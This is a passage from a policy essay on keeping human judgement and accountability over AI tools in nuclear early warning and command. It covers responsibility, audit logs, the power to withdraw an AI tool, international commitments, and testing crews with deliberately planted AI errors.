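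A slow crisis therefore needs hold points measured in hours. Before a report can support a change in alert level, someone other than its author should read the original sources. Each day, analysts could list the few claims the current assessment most depends on and recheck the oldest. They could also record their estimate of the base rate, with a reason for every change. When an alarm comes, the duty officers would then use an estimate the analysts had settled on before anyone was frightened, and the officers could see whether it rests on a summary that nobody has checked.

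## Assigning responsibility for the judgement

Many people contribute to the belief behind a nuclear order. Analysts estimate the base rate, officers read the sensors, commanders endorse the warning and a president listens to all of them, with software involved at every stage. If the belief proves wrong, each of them can blame someone else or the software, so designers have to decide beforehand who is responsible for each part of it.

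To be responsible in more than name, a person has to know what the AI contributed, be able to question it, have time to do so, have the authority to refuse what it suggests, and answer for the judgement afterwards. Governments already accept some of this for conventional weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, in which states wanted operators to have enough information about the weapon and the situation, to exercise judgement, and to be able to interrupt the system or switch it off. Their list does not include a minimum time to think, and time is especially short after a nuclear warning.

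### The duty officer, the commander and the head of state

| Condition | Duty officer | Senior commander | Head of state with sole authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows what the AI contributed | Yes, if the display separates it from the direct feeds | Only if the officer passes it on | Only if a briefer mentions it |
| Can question it | Can open a feed or call another post | Can question officers but rarely the software | Can question the briefers |
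| Has time | A minute or two | A few minutes | About seven minutes for the whole decision |
| Can refuse | Can withhold confirmation, but perhaps not stop an automatic alert | Can decline to endorse a warning, less clearly an order | Completely |
| Answers for it afterwards | To superiors and investigators | To superiors and the legislature | To the legislature and voters, if they survive |

Nobody in the table fully meets all five conditions. People of higher rank have more authority but know less about the evidence, so the person who can order a launch is least able to tell what the software did.

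The duty officer's main problem is a lack of authority. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer during the 1983 false alarm, could report that the alarm was false, but it may already have reached the General Staff automatically. When software sends alerts straight to higher command posts, people there already believe the alert by the time they hear the officer's doubts. An alert sent before the officer has assessed it should therefore be labelled "no officer has assessed this".

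Commanders can more easily refuse to endorse a warning than refuse an order that follows from it. General Kehler told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers must not carry out an illegal nuclear order, but when a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know exactly. An order based on a false alarm might also look legal to everyone who receives it. The power to refuse is therefore most useful at the warning stage.

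Having to answer for the decision afterwards is the weakest condition for a president. A leader who launches on a false alarm may leave no working court or electorate to answer to, so the prospect of later punishment probably won't make the decision much more careful. Presidents can still answer in peacetime for the process they would use. The law could require a president to approve the list of AI tools that may inform a launch decision, and to tell a committee of the legislature, in secret if necessary, what each one does.

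India already formally separates advice on nuclear use from the authority to order it. Su and colleagues write that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council provides inputs for the decision. A body formally tasked with providing inputs could also be responsible for their quality.

### Ownership, reasons and records

Because no one person can meet the conditions for the whole judgement, it has to be divided among people who can each meet them for a part. Each claim in a warning therefore needs a named owner. In the earlier example of five heat sources over a missile field, the duty officer would be responsible for the statement that one satellite has detected them and nothing has confirmed the detection. The head of the warning centre would be responsible for the estimate that they are missiles, a senior intelligence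 officer for the base rate, and the president for deciding what to do.

Some of the people responsible for part of the judgement will not be at the command post during an alarm. They include the people who chose the software's alert setting, accepted the test results, and last verified each stored record. In the Minab case, apparently nobody was responsible for getting an analyst's correction into the target database.

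The owner of an assessment should add a sentence or two of reasons, at least one of which comes from something the AI has not processed. "I read the intercept, and it names the component" would qualify, but "The chatbot identified nuclear components" would not. An owner who has no such reason can still send the report up the chain, but must label it "AI only", and nobody may count it as confirmation. The label would prevent an AI's claim from gaining credibility merely because an officer forwarded it, as apparently happened with the report about the Chinese ship.

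A missile warning leaves no time for written reasons, so the officer could press one of three buttons instead: "direct feed agrees", "direct feed disagrees" or "I have not checked". Officers will sometimes press "agrees" without looking at the feed. Reviewers can catch this by comparing the answers with a log of which feeds the officer opened.

The system should keep that log itself. By his own account, Petrov received a reprimand for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, when he had his hands full with telephones. An automatic record should hold:

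- what each screen showed, second by second
- the software's version, settings and inputs
- which feeds the officers opened
- what each owner reported, and when

Investigators need the original output because they may not be able to reproduce it, as NORAD found after the 1979 false alarm. An office outside both the command and the contractor should hold a copy so that neither can edit it. Any officer under investigation should be able to see that copy.

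### Declaring a tool unreliable

Any duty officer should be able to withdraw an AI tool during a shift. Once an officer does so, the tool's output no longer counts as evidence that an alarm is real or false. Standing orders that depend on its alerts switch to the direct sensor feeds, and the other command posts learn of the withdrawal at once. Technical staff restore the tool after testing it, and a commander who wants an answer from it should not be able to restore it alone.

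Officers can know that equipment is faulty without changing what they do. On 6 June 1980 the command posts already knew that NORAD's equipment was producing false data, yet SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Formally withdrawing the equipment would have helped only if the standing orders had specified what to do afterwards.

Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in the nuclear domain, modelled on a commitment that technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Shutting down software that only gives advice does not end its influence, because people remember what it has told them. The officer who withdraws a tool should therefore also notify everyone who received its output and give them a list of the assessments that relied on it. The mechanism is also useless if the tool has replaced the direct feeds, since withdrawing it would leave the crew with nothing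 to look at.

Officers will use these powers only if doing so is safe for their careers. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. His question was about launch orders rather than warnings, but an officer who doubts a warning could reasonably expect similar treatment.

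A ban on formal punishment would not be enough to protect officers who report doubts. Nuclear forces take people off duty when supervisors question their reliability, and a supervisor can use that power against a dissenter without bringing any charge. A body outside the chain of command should therefore review any removal that follows a report of doubt. The protection should cover honest doubt that proves mistaken, because an officer can't know in advance whether a doubt is correct. It should not cover falsifying a record or ignoring a required check.

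### When the last human takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A duty officer is an obvious candidate because the officer is the last person to handle the warning, and an inquiry can name one officer much more quickly than it can reconstruct years of design decisions.

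Unfair blame also changes how officers treat the software. Suppose an officer thinks the AI is wrong with probability q and cares only about avoiding blame. B(override) is the blame for overriding an AI that was right, and B(follow) is the blame for following one that was wrong. The officer will override it only when q is above

B(override) / (B(override) + B(follow))

Suppose an officer wants only to avoid blame, and overriding a correct AI brings five times as much blame as following a wrong one. The officer must then be more than 83% sure that the AI is wrong before contradicting it. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 17%. Real officers also care about the consequences for the world, so the effect would be smaller than this. But an organisation's disciplinary habits could still produce automation bias or algorithm aversion without any change to the software or training.

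An inquiry should therefore give decisions to follow the AI the same scrutiny as decisions to override it. It should also ask whether the officer could have reached a different judgement with the information on the screen and the time available. If not, responsibility lies with whoever approved the display, setting or schedule that prevented it.

One objection to sharing responsibility among designers, testers, analysts and officers is that nobody will feel much of it. This is a real danger when an inquiry finds that "the system" failed. Naming an owner for each claim or decision reduces the danger, because that owner answers fully for it instead of holding a small share of the whole. The French armed forces' ethics committee takes a similar position in an opinion on military AI in general, quoted by Su and colleagues. It calls for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and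 execution" whatever functions the AI performs. That wording covers the people who use a system more clearly than those who build and approve it.

### What governments have promised

No government has publicly committed itself to all five conditions. Existing commitments concern human control in general and differ in how much of the process they cover. Su and colleagues collect many of the national statements. The main multilateral text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

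| Commitment | What it places under human control | Reach into warning and advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | Yes, for tools the government considers critical |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Execution of a president's decision, which must require positive human action | None stated |
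| British and French statements | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, with the same condition |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if a state counts warning as part of them |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, May 2026 | Nothing, because it agreed no final document | None |
| Nuclear ban treaty review conference, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early-warning systems | Yes, by name |

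A president could keep the Biden–Xi promise even if AI wrote the entire briefing. The American statute has a similar gap. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including those on the functioning of weapons and the validation of orders, but did not mention the assessment that leads to an order. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 addressed only the launch, and would have banned the use of government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

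Like the American statement, the British and French statements use the word "informing" and leave each government to decide which actions are critical. The United States has a looser standard for conventional weapons. A Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for autonomous weapons. A data-fusion tool used for both nuclear and conventional missions could easily enter service without anyone deciding that the nuclear policy applies to it.

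The other nuclear-armed states have said less. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied the technology. He could revise this judgement about the state of the technology as it improves. Pakistan has endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a set of principles from an international summit process on military AI.

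None of these commitments is a treaty obligation. A new administration can replace a posture review, the American statute is a statement of policy, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch weapons by themselves, but according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, they have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

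### The votes at the United Nations

Six states without nuclear weapons, including Austria, Kazakhstan and Mexico, submitted the draft of resolution 80/23 in October 2025 (UN General Assembly records). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record). Every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

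The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. Its preamble mentions "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times, which is close to the concern about AI advice. But it treats automation bias as a problem in training data and algorithm design, and does not mention the officers who may rely too much on the output.

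The resolution's scope depends partly on how a state defines command, control and communications. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes situational awareness and planning, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command-and-control systems. Under a narrow definition, the resolution might not cover early warning.

At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty avoided this ambiguity by naming early-warning systems in their call for nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The clearest wording therefore comes from the forum with the least influence over those states. The Non-Proliferation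 Treaty conference, which includes the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, had ended in May without consensus, even though the chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

Voting against resolution 80/23 does not imply support for automated launch. Klare reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general on the grounds that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar general resolution a year earlier.

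Some states without nuclear weapons have the opposite objection. In closed meetings, their officials worried that endorsing human control would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues write that, for this reason, the updated 2023 Political Declaration, an American-led statement on military AI, omitted a sentence on human control. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 probably had this worry in mind when they attached the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each of its demands about human control.

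Mennesson and Harjani see the resolution as a key platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session. But ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls it a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. For a designer, the resolution is probably most useful as a request that officials can cite when asking their own government to publish a policy.

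### Proposals for shared standards

Militaries are adopting AI faster than diplomats are agreeing on rules for it. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that speed may endanger human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn human control from a political principle into operational safeguards. Only some of the proposals for doing so would affect a duty officer.

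Getting more states to sign a declaration would be the easiest option. Su and colleagues suggest returning to the sentence that negotiators dropped in 2023. That sentence would help with warning and advice only if negotiators kept the word "informing" and specified which functions count as critical.

They also propose testing standards that are stricter for nuclear systems, just as the European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk civilian uses. Perry World House adds that this is a practical place to start because much of the technology is commercial. The standards for testing it are therefore already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement without describing a classified programme. Such standards would cover the tools that produce warnings and advice, but would not ensure that an officer has the time or authority to reject a well-tested tool's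 output.

A third possibility is for states to agree on rules of behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and in 1989 for avoiding other dangerous military activities. Such rules suit AI-guided weapons better than AI advice, because the other side can see a ship turn away but can't see what an officer does with an AI assessment. Rules could still protect the sensors that officers use to check an alarm. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars. If states agreed not to attack such radars, officers would be more likely to have a second sensor when they need one.

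Finally, states could share safety methods, as they have done with permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The rules on ownership and records seem well suited to sharing because they contain no sensor data and do not depend on particular software. For example, a state could adopt a rival's form for recording reasons without learning about the rival's satellites.

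### What a state could disclose

Other states would have little way to check any of these promises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to eliminate the SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an officer was free to reject an AI's assessment. The paper suggests confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

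| Subject | A state could publish | It should keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evidence | That fused AI output never counts as a second source | Sensor coverage and error rates |
| Ownership | Which post answers for each kind of assessment | Names and shift patterns |
| Withdrawing a tool | That any duty officer can do it, and how the rules protect them | What triggers a withdrawal |
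| Records | Who holds them, for how long, and who may inspect them | The records themselves |
| Testing | The public standard a tool must meet | Test scenarios and results |

Disclosing the secrets in the last column would help an attacker. For example, an attacker who knew what makes officers withdraw a tool could create those conditions just before a strike. The published rules would reveal much less, though a state that relies on vulnerable missiles may worry that even publishing these rules makes it look slow to respond.

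Governments disclose far less than this. In 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research to identify, understand and mitigate the risks was under way. Resolution 80/23 would allow an answer that short, because reporting under it is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security".

An unverified statement can still be useful at home. Legislators can ask whether the command follows the published rule, and an officer who withdraws a tool can cite that rule when a superior objects. Allies can ask for the same rules before connecting their sensors to the system. Even a rival that assumes the statement is false loses nothing by asking for details.

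## Testing the process and watching for drift

A tired crew may skip the rules about who owns a judgement, who challenges it and how long to wait. A reviewer therefore has to test the people, software, displays and standing orders together, before the process enters service and regularly afterwards. Testing the AI alone can show that it sometimes gives bad advice, but not whether a crew would notice.

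Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reduces the matter to one question: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Stein writes about civil regulators who review the safety of nuclear plants over months, much slower work than missile warning. But most of the paper's evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals and air defence, where people had seconds or minutes. In one finding, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so in a simulator. This is a good reason to run exercises instead of asking officers what they would do.

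### Designing the exercise

The basic test compares how crews perform with and without the AI. Each crew works through half the cases with the AI and half without, in random order, and the next crew swaps the two halves, so neither practice nor an easier set of cases can favour one condition. Crews keep the direct sensor feeds in both conditions.

Testers should also introduce errors into some of the AI's outputs, because an exercise in which the software always works would not show how much bad advice harms users' judgement. In a randomised study of American clinicians that Stein cites, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference.

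In some cases, then, the AI should report an attack that is not happening. In others, it should report nothing during a real attack, to test for omission errors, which the West Point experiment could not test for. It should sometimes give a harmless explanation for a real attack, because a crew that believes a false all-clear may stand down. Most outputs should stay unaltered, or crews will learn to distrust them all.

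Past false alarms are a natural source of test cases. But a crew that learns from them that strange warnings are always false will be dangerous during a real attack, so each case needs to be paired with one that begins in much the same way but turns out to be real.

| Modelled on | False-alarm version | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1979 | Simulated attack data reaches the displays while the sensors detect nothing | Satellites confirm the same picture a minute later |
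| June 1980 | Command posts receive different missile counts | A real attack begins while a known fault corrupts one post's count |
| September 1983 | Sunlight looks like five missiles before radar could detect any | Five missiles are on the way |
| January 1995 | A research rocket rises, and its announcement never reached the crew | A submarine missile follows a similar track |

The June 1980 case is also worth running with fusion software that merges the mismatched counts into one plausible number, to test whether crews still become suspicious.

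Surprise makes an exercise more realistic, but a command should never create it by putting false attacks on live displays, as happened by accident in 1979. Crews should know that they are in a simulator with no outgoing communication lines, but not which outputs the testers have altered.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record | A bad sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | Share of real attacks that the crew calls attacks | Fewer with the AI, especially when it reports nothing |
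| False alarms | Share of harmless events that the crew calls attacks | More with the AI |
| Time to first doubt | Seconds from the alert until someone gives a reason to question it | Longer with the AI, or no doubt at all |
| Sources opened | Feeds opened and calls made before the verdict | Fewer with the AI |
| Right overrides | Share of the AI's wrong outputs that the crew rejects | Low or falling |
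| Wrong overrides | Share of the AI's correct outputs that the crew rejects | High or rising |

Reviewers need to know how often a crew overrode the AI when it was wrong and how often when it was right, because a crew that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first measure. They also need the estimates that officers recorded before seeing the AI's output, to tell a crew that considered bad advice and rejected it from one that never considered it.

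A rough benchmark for time to first doubt comes from 1979, when officials at two command posts found grounds for doubt within sixty seconds. Testers should time whole crews, since adding a second officer may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

### When more hits are not progress

Suppose an exercise produces these invented results. The last two columns use the earlier formulas for sensitivity (the ability to tell attacks from non-attacks) and criterion (the readiness to say "attack").

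| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity, d' | Criterion, c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| With AI | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

For the crews with AI, z is 1.645 for hits and −0.842 for false alarms, so d' is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 and c is −(1.645 − 0.842)/2 = −0.40.

Crews using the AI missed half as many attacks because they were more willing to call an event an attack, not because they were better at telling attacks from harmless events. A supplier could still truthfully announce the halving of misses. A commander could have got nearly the same result without buying the software, by telling crews to accept weaker evidence. At the original sensitivity, a criterion of −0.40 gives 95% hits and 19% false alarms.

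Whether the shift does harm depends on what action follows the crew's verdict. In 100,000 events with the earlier base rate of one attack in a thousand, crews with the AI would catch 95 attacks instead of 90, and would raise about 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. That is about 2,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. The shift would therefore do more harm than good at every step in the earlier table of illustrative thresholds, where a miss is at most 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio for convening a conference.

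The crew's verdict also changes in value as evidence. The likelihood ratio of "attack" falls from 9 to 4.75, so a commander who hears it should be less convinced than before. The likelihood ratio of "no attack" falls from 1/9 to 1/16, making that verdict stronger evidence that there is no attack. Procedures that rely on the crew's verdict need to be adjusted for both changes.

Reviewers can then look for the cause by separating the harmless events that the AI flagged as attacks from those it didn't. If the extra false alarms come mostly from events where the testers planted a false "attack" warning from the AI, the crews are over-relying on the tool. If they come from events that the AI never flagged, working with it has probably made the crews expect attacks more often, and a better display may not fix that.

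### What small samples can't show

With 100 attacks and 100 harmless events in each condition, the margin of error on the change in criterion would be about 0.34, so a shift of 0.40 would be just detectable. The margin on the change in sensitivity would be about 0.69, so the exercise couldn't rule out that the AI had made the crews noticeably better or worse at recognising attacks. Even this exercise would take 100 hours at 15 minutes a case.

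Rare failures are much harder to exclude. Suppose a crew recommends launch on a false alarm with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent trials pass without this failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

A run of 300 trials without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very reassuring, because NORAD would have held 10,000 missile display conferences in about four years if it had continued at its 1979 and early 1980 pace.

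The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which trials with the same crew are not. If ten crews do 30 trials each and results within each crew are slightly correlated (0.1), the 300 trials give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the failure rate could be nearly 4%.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the large general-purpose models used in defence should meet the same established risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. This is reasonable, but no command could show through exercises alone that its crews meet a very strict threshold, because people can't work through millions of cases the way unattended software can.

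The argument for a very low failure rate has to come from the design rather than from test results. For instance, the design might include a second sensor whose data the same software has not processed. If two groups each wrongly endorse one false alarm in 100, and their errors are independent, both will endorse the same one in only one of every 10,000 false alarms. Exercises can test whether the errors are independent by giving both groups the same misleading cases and counting how often they fail together. A bad result is enough to reject a process, but passing mostly means that the obvious faults are gone.

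### How realistic exercises are

Participants in an exercise know that no missiles are coming. In a real crisis, fear might make a crew follow the software more readily or make it freeze, and exercises cannot show which. Attacks are also far too common in exercises. People who expect frequent attacks will probably report them more readily than officers who have seen thousands of harmless events, so the difference between crews with and without AI is likely to carry over to real duty better than either group's absolute score. Including long stretches of harmless events before each test case would help reduce this bias.

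When an exercise reconstructs a past alarm, testers can roughly check its realism by comparing crews' response times with the original ones. In June 1980 the command posts took minutes to dismiss the false data. If crews without AI dismiss a reconstruction of that alarm in seconds, they have probably recognised it or have too little else to attend to.

Wargames for senior leaders are further from reality and much harder to repeat. The Taiwan exercise described earlier produced a single nuclear decision. A game like that can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought of, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that failure would occur.

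The results also depend on who plays the president. Defense Daily reported that a House subcommittee had recommended requiring the president to take part in at least one large-scale nuclear command event. An exercise with a stand-in leaves out the person whose reaction matters most. Designers should at least give the stand-in realistic conditions, with advisers who arrive late and a briefing by telephone.

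### Skill loss and changing habits

A process can pass every test when it enters service and later deteriorate without any change to the software. Stein describes how people who work with a reliable system for months or years check it less and lose the skills they would need when it fails. The evidence for this in nuclear work is thin. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from regulators is limited. Nobody has published measurements from nuclear command, but the mechanism is plausible enough to justify making them.

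Skill loss can make the AI look more useful. Suppose when the AI enters service, crews score a sensitivity of 2.6 without it and 2.8 with it. Two years later, they score 2.0 without it and still 2.8 with it. The AI's apparent benefit has grown from 0.2 to 0.8, but crews using it perform no better than before, and the command is much worse off if the software fails. Reviewers should therefore compare each year's unaided score with the original unaided score.

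Testing the process requires regular exercises with the AI switched off. American guidance for civil nuclear plants already calls for designers to show that operators can take over when automation fails. Stein adds that an organisation can keep this ability only if the underlying data, older analysis tools and manual procedures remain available. A command that removed its direct sensor displays to save money could not run these exercises.

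Habits can also change without anyone deciding they should. If the log shows that officers opened the radar feed for 95% of alerts in the first month and 60% a year later, the written procedure no longer describes what crews do. Supervisors may then rewrite the procedure to match, which makes the lower standard official, so it no longer looks like a problem.

During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified them as threats, killing three people. According to the analysis that Stein cites, the crews trusted those classifications too much, and their training had put too little emphasis on checking them independently. The analysis attributed the problem more to development, training and organisational culture than to individual crews. A nuclear reviewer should therefore examine how a command trains and rewards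 its crews as well as their test scores.

Stein recommends tracking how often people accept the AI's output, how thoroughly they verify it and how many planted errors they catch. These figures will be noisy in a small command. If crews caught 18 of 20 planted errors last year and 15 of 20 this year, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. It makes sense to check the logs after one bad quarter and to act after several in a row.

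Aviation training that exposes people to deliberate automation failures reduces over-reliance more than warnings do, but does not eliminate it. Experiments that Stein cites also found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors. Following a procedure did not give the same protection, so adding another procedural step may achieve little.

### Retesting and withdrawing a tool

A tool needs retesting after a model update, but also after a change in training data, sensors, display design or staffing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on any individual model. By that reasoning, giving an unchanged tool to a new group of users can matter as much as changing its code.

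The command does not need to repeat the whole programme for every new version. Technicians can run the new version on stored cases and compare its outputs with the old version's. Crews then work through the cases where the output changed, along with some that neither they nor the supplier has seen. Until the new version passes, it can run on live data with its output hidden from officers. If an urgent security fix leaves no time for this, standing orders should require officers to rely on the direct feeds until the retest is complete.

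The command should write its withdrawal criteria before it comes to depend on the tool. These are illustrative:

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The tool reports an attack that no sensor supports, or someone updates it without notice | Suspend it immediately |
| Crews' criterion shifts beyond a written limit with no gain in sensitivity | Suspend it until a changed alert setting or display passes a retest |
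| Crews catch fewer planted errors for several quarters | Retrain them, and suspend the tool if they don't recover |
| Unaided crews fall below their original score | Restrict the tool and increase practice without it |
| Nobody can explain a serious error, or the tool fails two retests | Withdraw it permanently |

One objection to strict criteria is that they could remove a flawed tool that still outperforms tired people. This is a fair point about tolerable faults, so the tool should be compared with crews working unaided, not with perfection. The objection is less persuasive when those crews perform poorly because the tool has eroded their skills. A command in that position can't safely keep or withdraw the tool, and its first task is to retrain people to work without it.

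### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews are the closest thing governments have to an audit of the whole process. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, called for a new generation of them. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. They also address mistaken use after a false warning, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). A state can conduct one without a treaty or another state's agreement.

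The United States is the only country to have held two failsafe reviews. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered the committee that conducted the first, and it reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee had to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order promptly and reliably. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee set out more than 50 steps. The government has released only a redacted version of the committee's report.

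Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for 2022. According to the Pentagon's description, which Andreasen quotes, the review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment. It therefore included the part of the process where AI is most likely to shape a belief about an attack. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing on it, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Public accounts don't show how closely the reviewers examined AI. The review predates both the military's experience with AI in the Iran war and the 2026 call for software to fuse threat data.

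NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI. It warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that governments can adequately test and validate the technology. It also wants a better understanding of where AI is used, including in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations outside nuclear command. A review confined to nuclear systems could miss a tool like the chatbot that wrote the false report about the Chinese ship.

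Widening the scope of fail-safe reviews is sensible, but the interval between them matters as much. The two American reviews finished 32 years apart, while a supplier may update its software many times in one year. A fail-safe review can check whether a command has sound arrangements for exercises, retesting and withdrawal, but it can't replace them.

### Who can audit a secret system

The people who know a warning system best usually have a stake in approving it, because they work for the command that relies on it or the contractor that sells it. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24*, on nuclear posture, requires designated officials to assess the nuclear command and control system in every even-numbered year. That is frequent enough to catch some drift, but the government is still assessing itself.

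The usual compromise is to use outsiders with security clearances. The 1992 committee relied on people outside government for its independence, according to NTI's Korean summary of its report (2026). APLN's *Failsafe Reviews* likewise describes trusted national experts working in secret, with each state free to decide whether to publish their findings. For AI, people who know enough are hard to find. NTI observes that the builders of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. An audit team needs both kinds of expertise, and few specialists in either field will hold the clearances to see everything.

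Foreign inspectors are an unlikely alternative. Few governments would let a rival watch their crews fail, and Lin expects verifying limits on nuclear AI to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

A government can partly overcome the shortage by dividing the work. Specialists without security clearances can design the exercises, choose the measures and check the statistics, using invented cases. Civil nuclear regulation is a partial precedent, since the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (2024) jointly published principles for deploying AI and disclosed no plant's secrets in doing so. Cleared auditors can then write the real cases, run them without notice and compare a random sample of the command's logs with its reports. They should keep the cases to themselves, because a contractor who has seen them can tune the software to pass.

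The auditors should report their findings to both the command and a legislative committee that can hear them in secret. Outside a crisis, the auditors need the power to suspend a tool until it passes a retest. If they can only make recommendations, a command that has come to depend on the tool will find reasons to keep using it.
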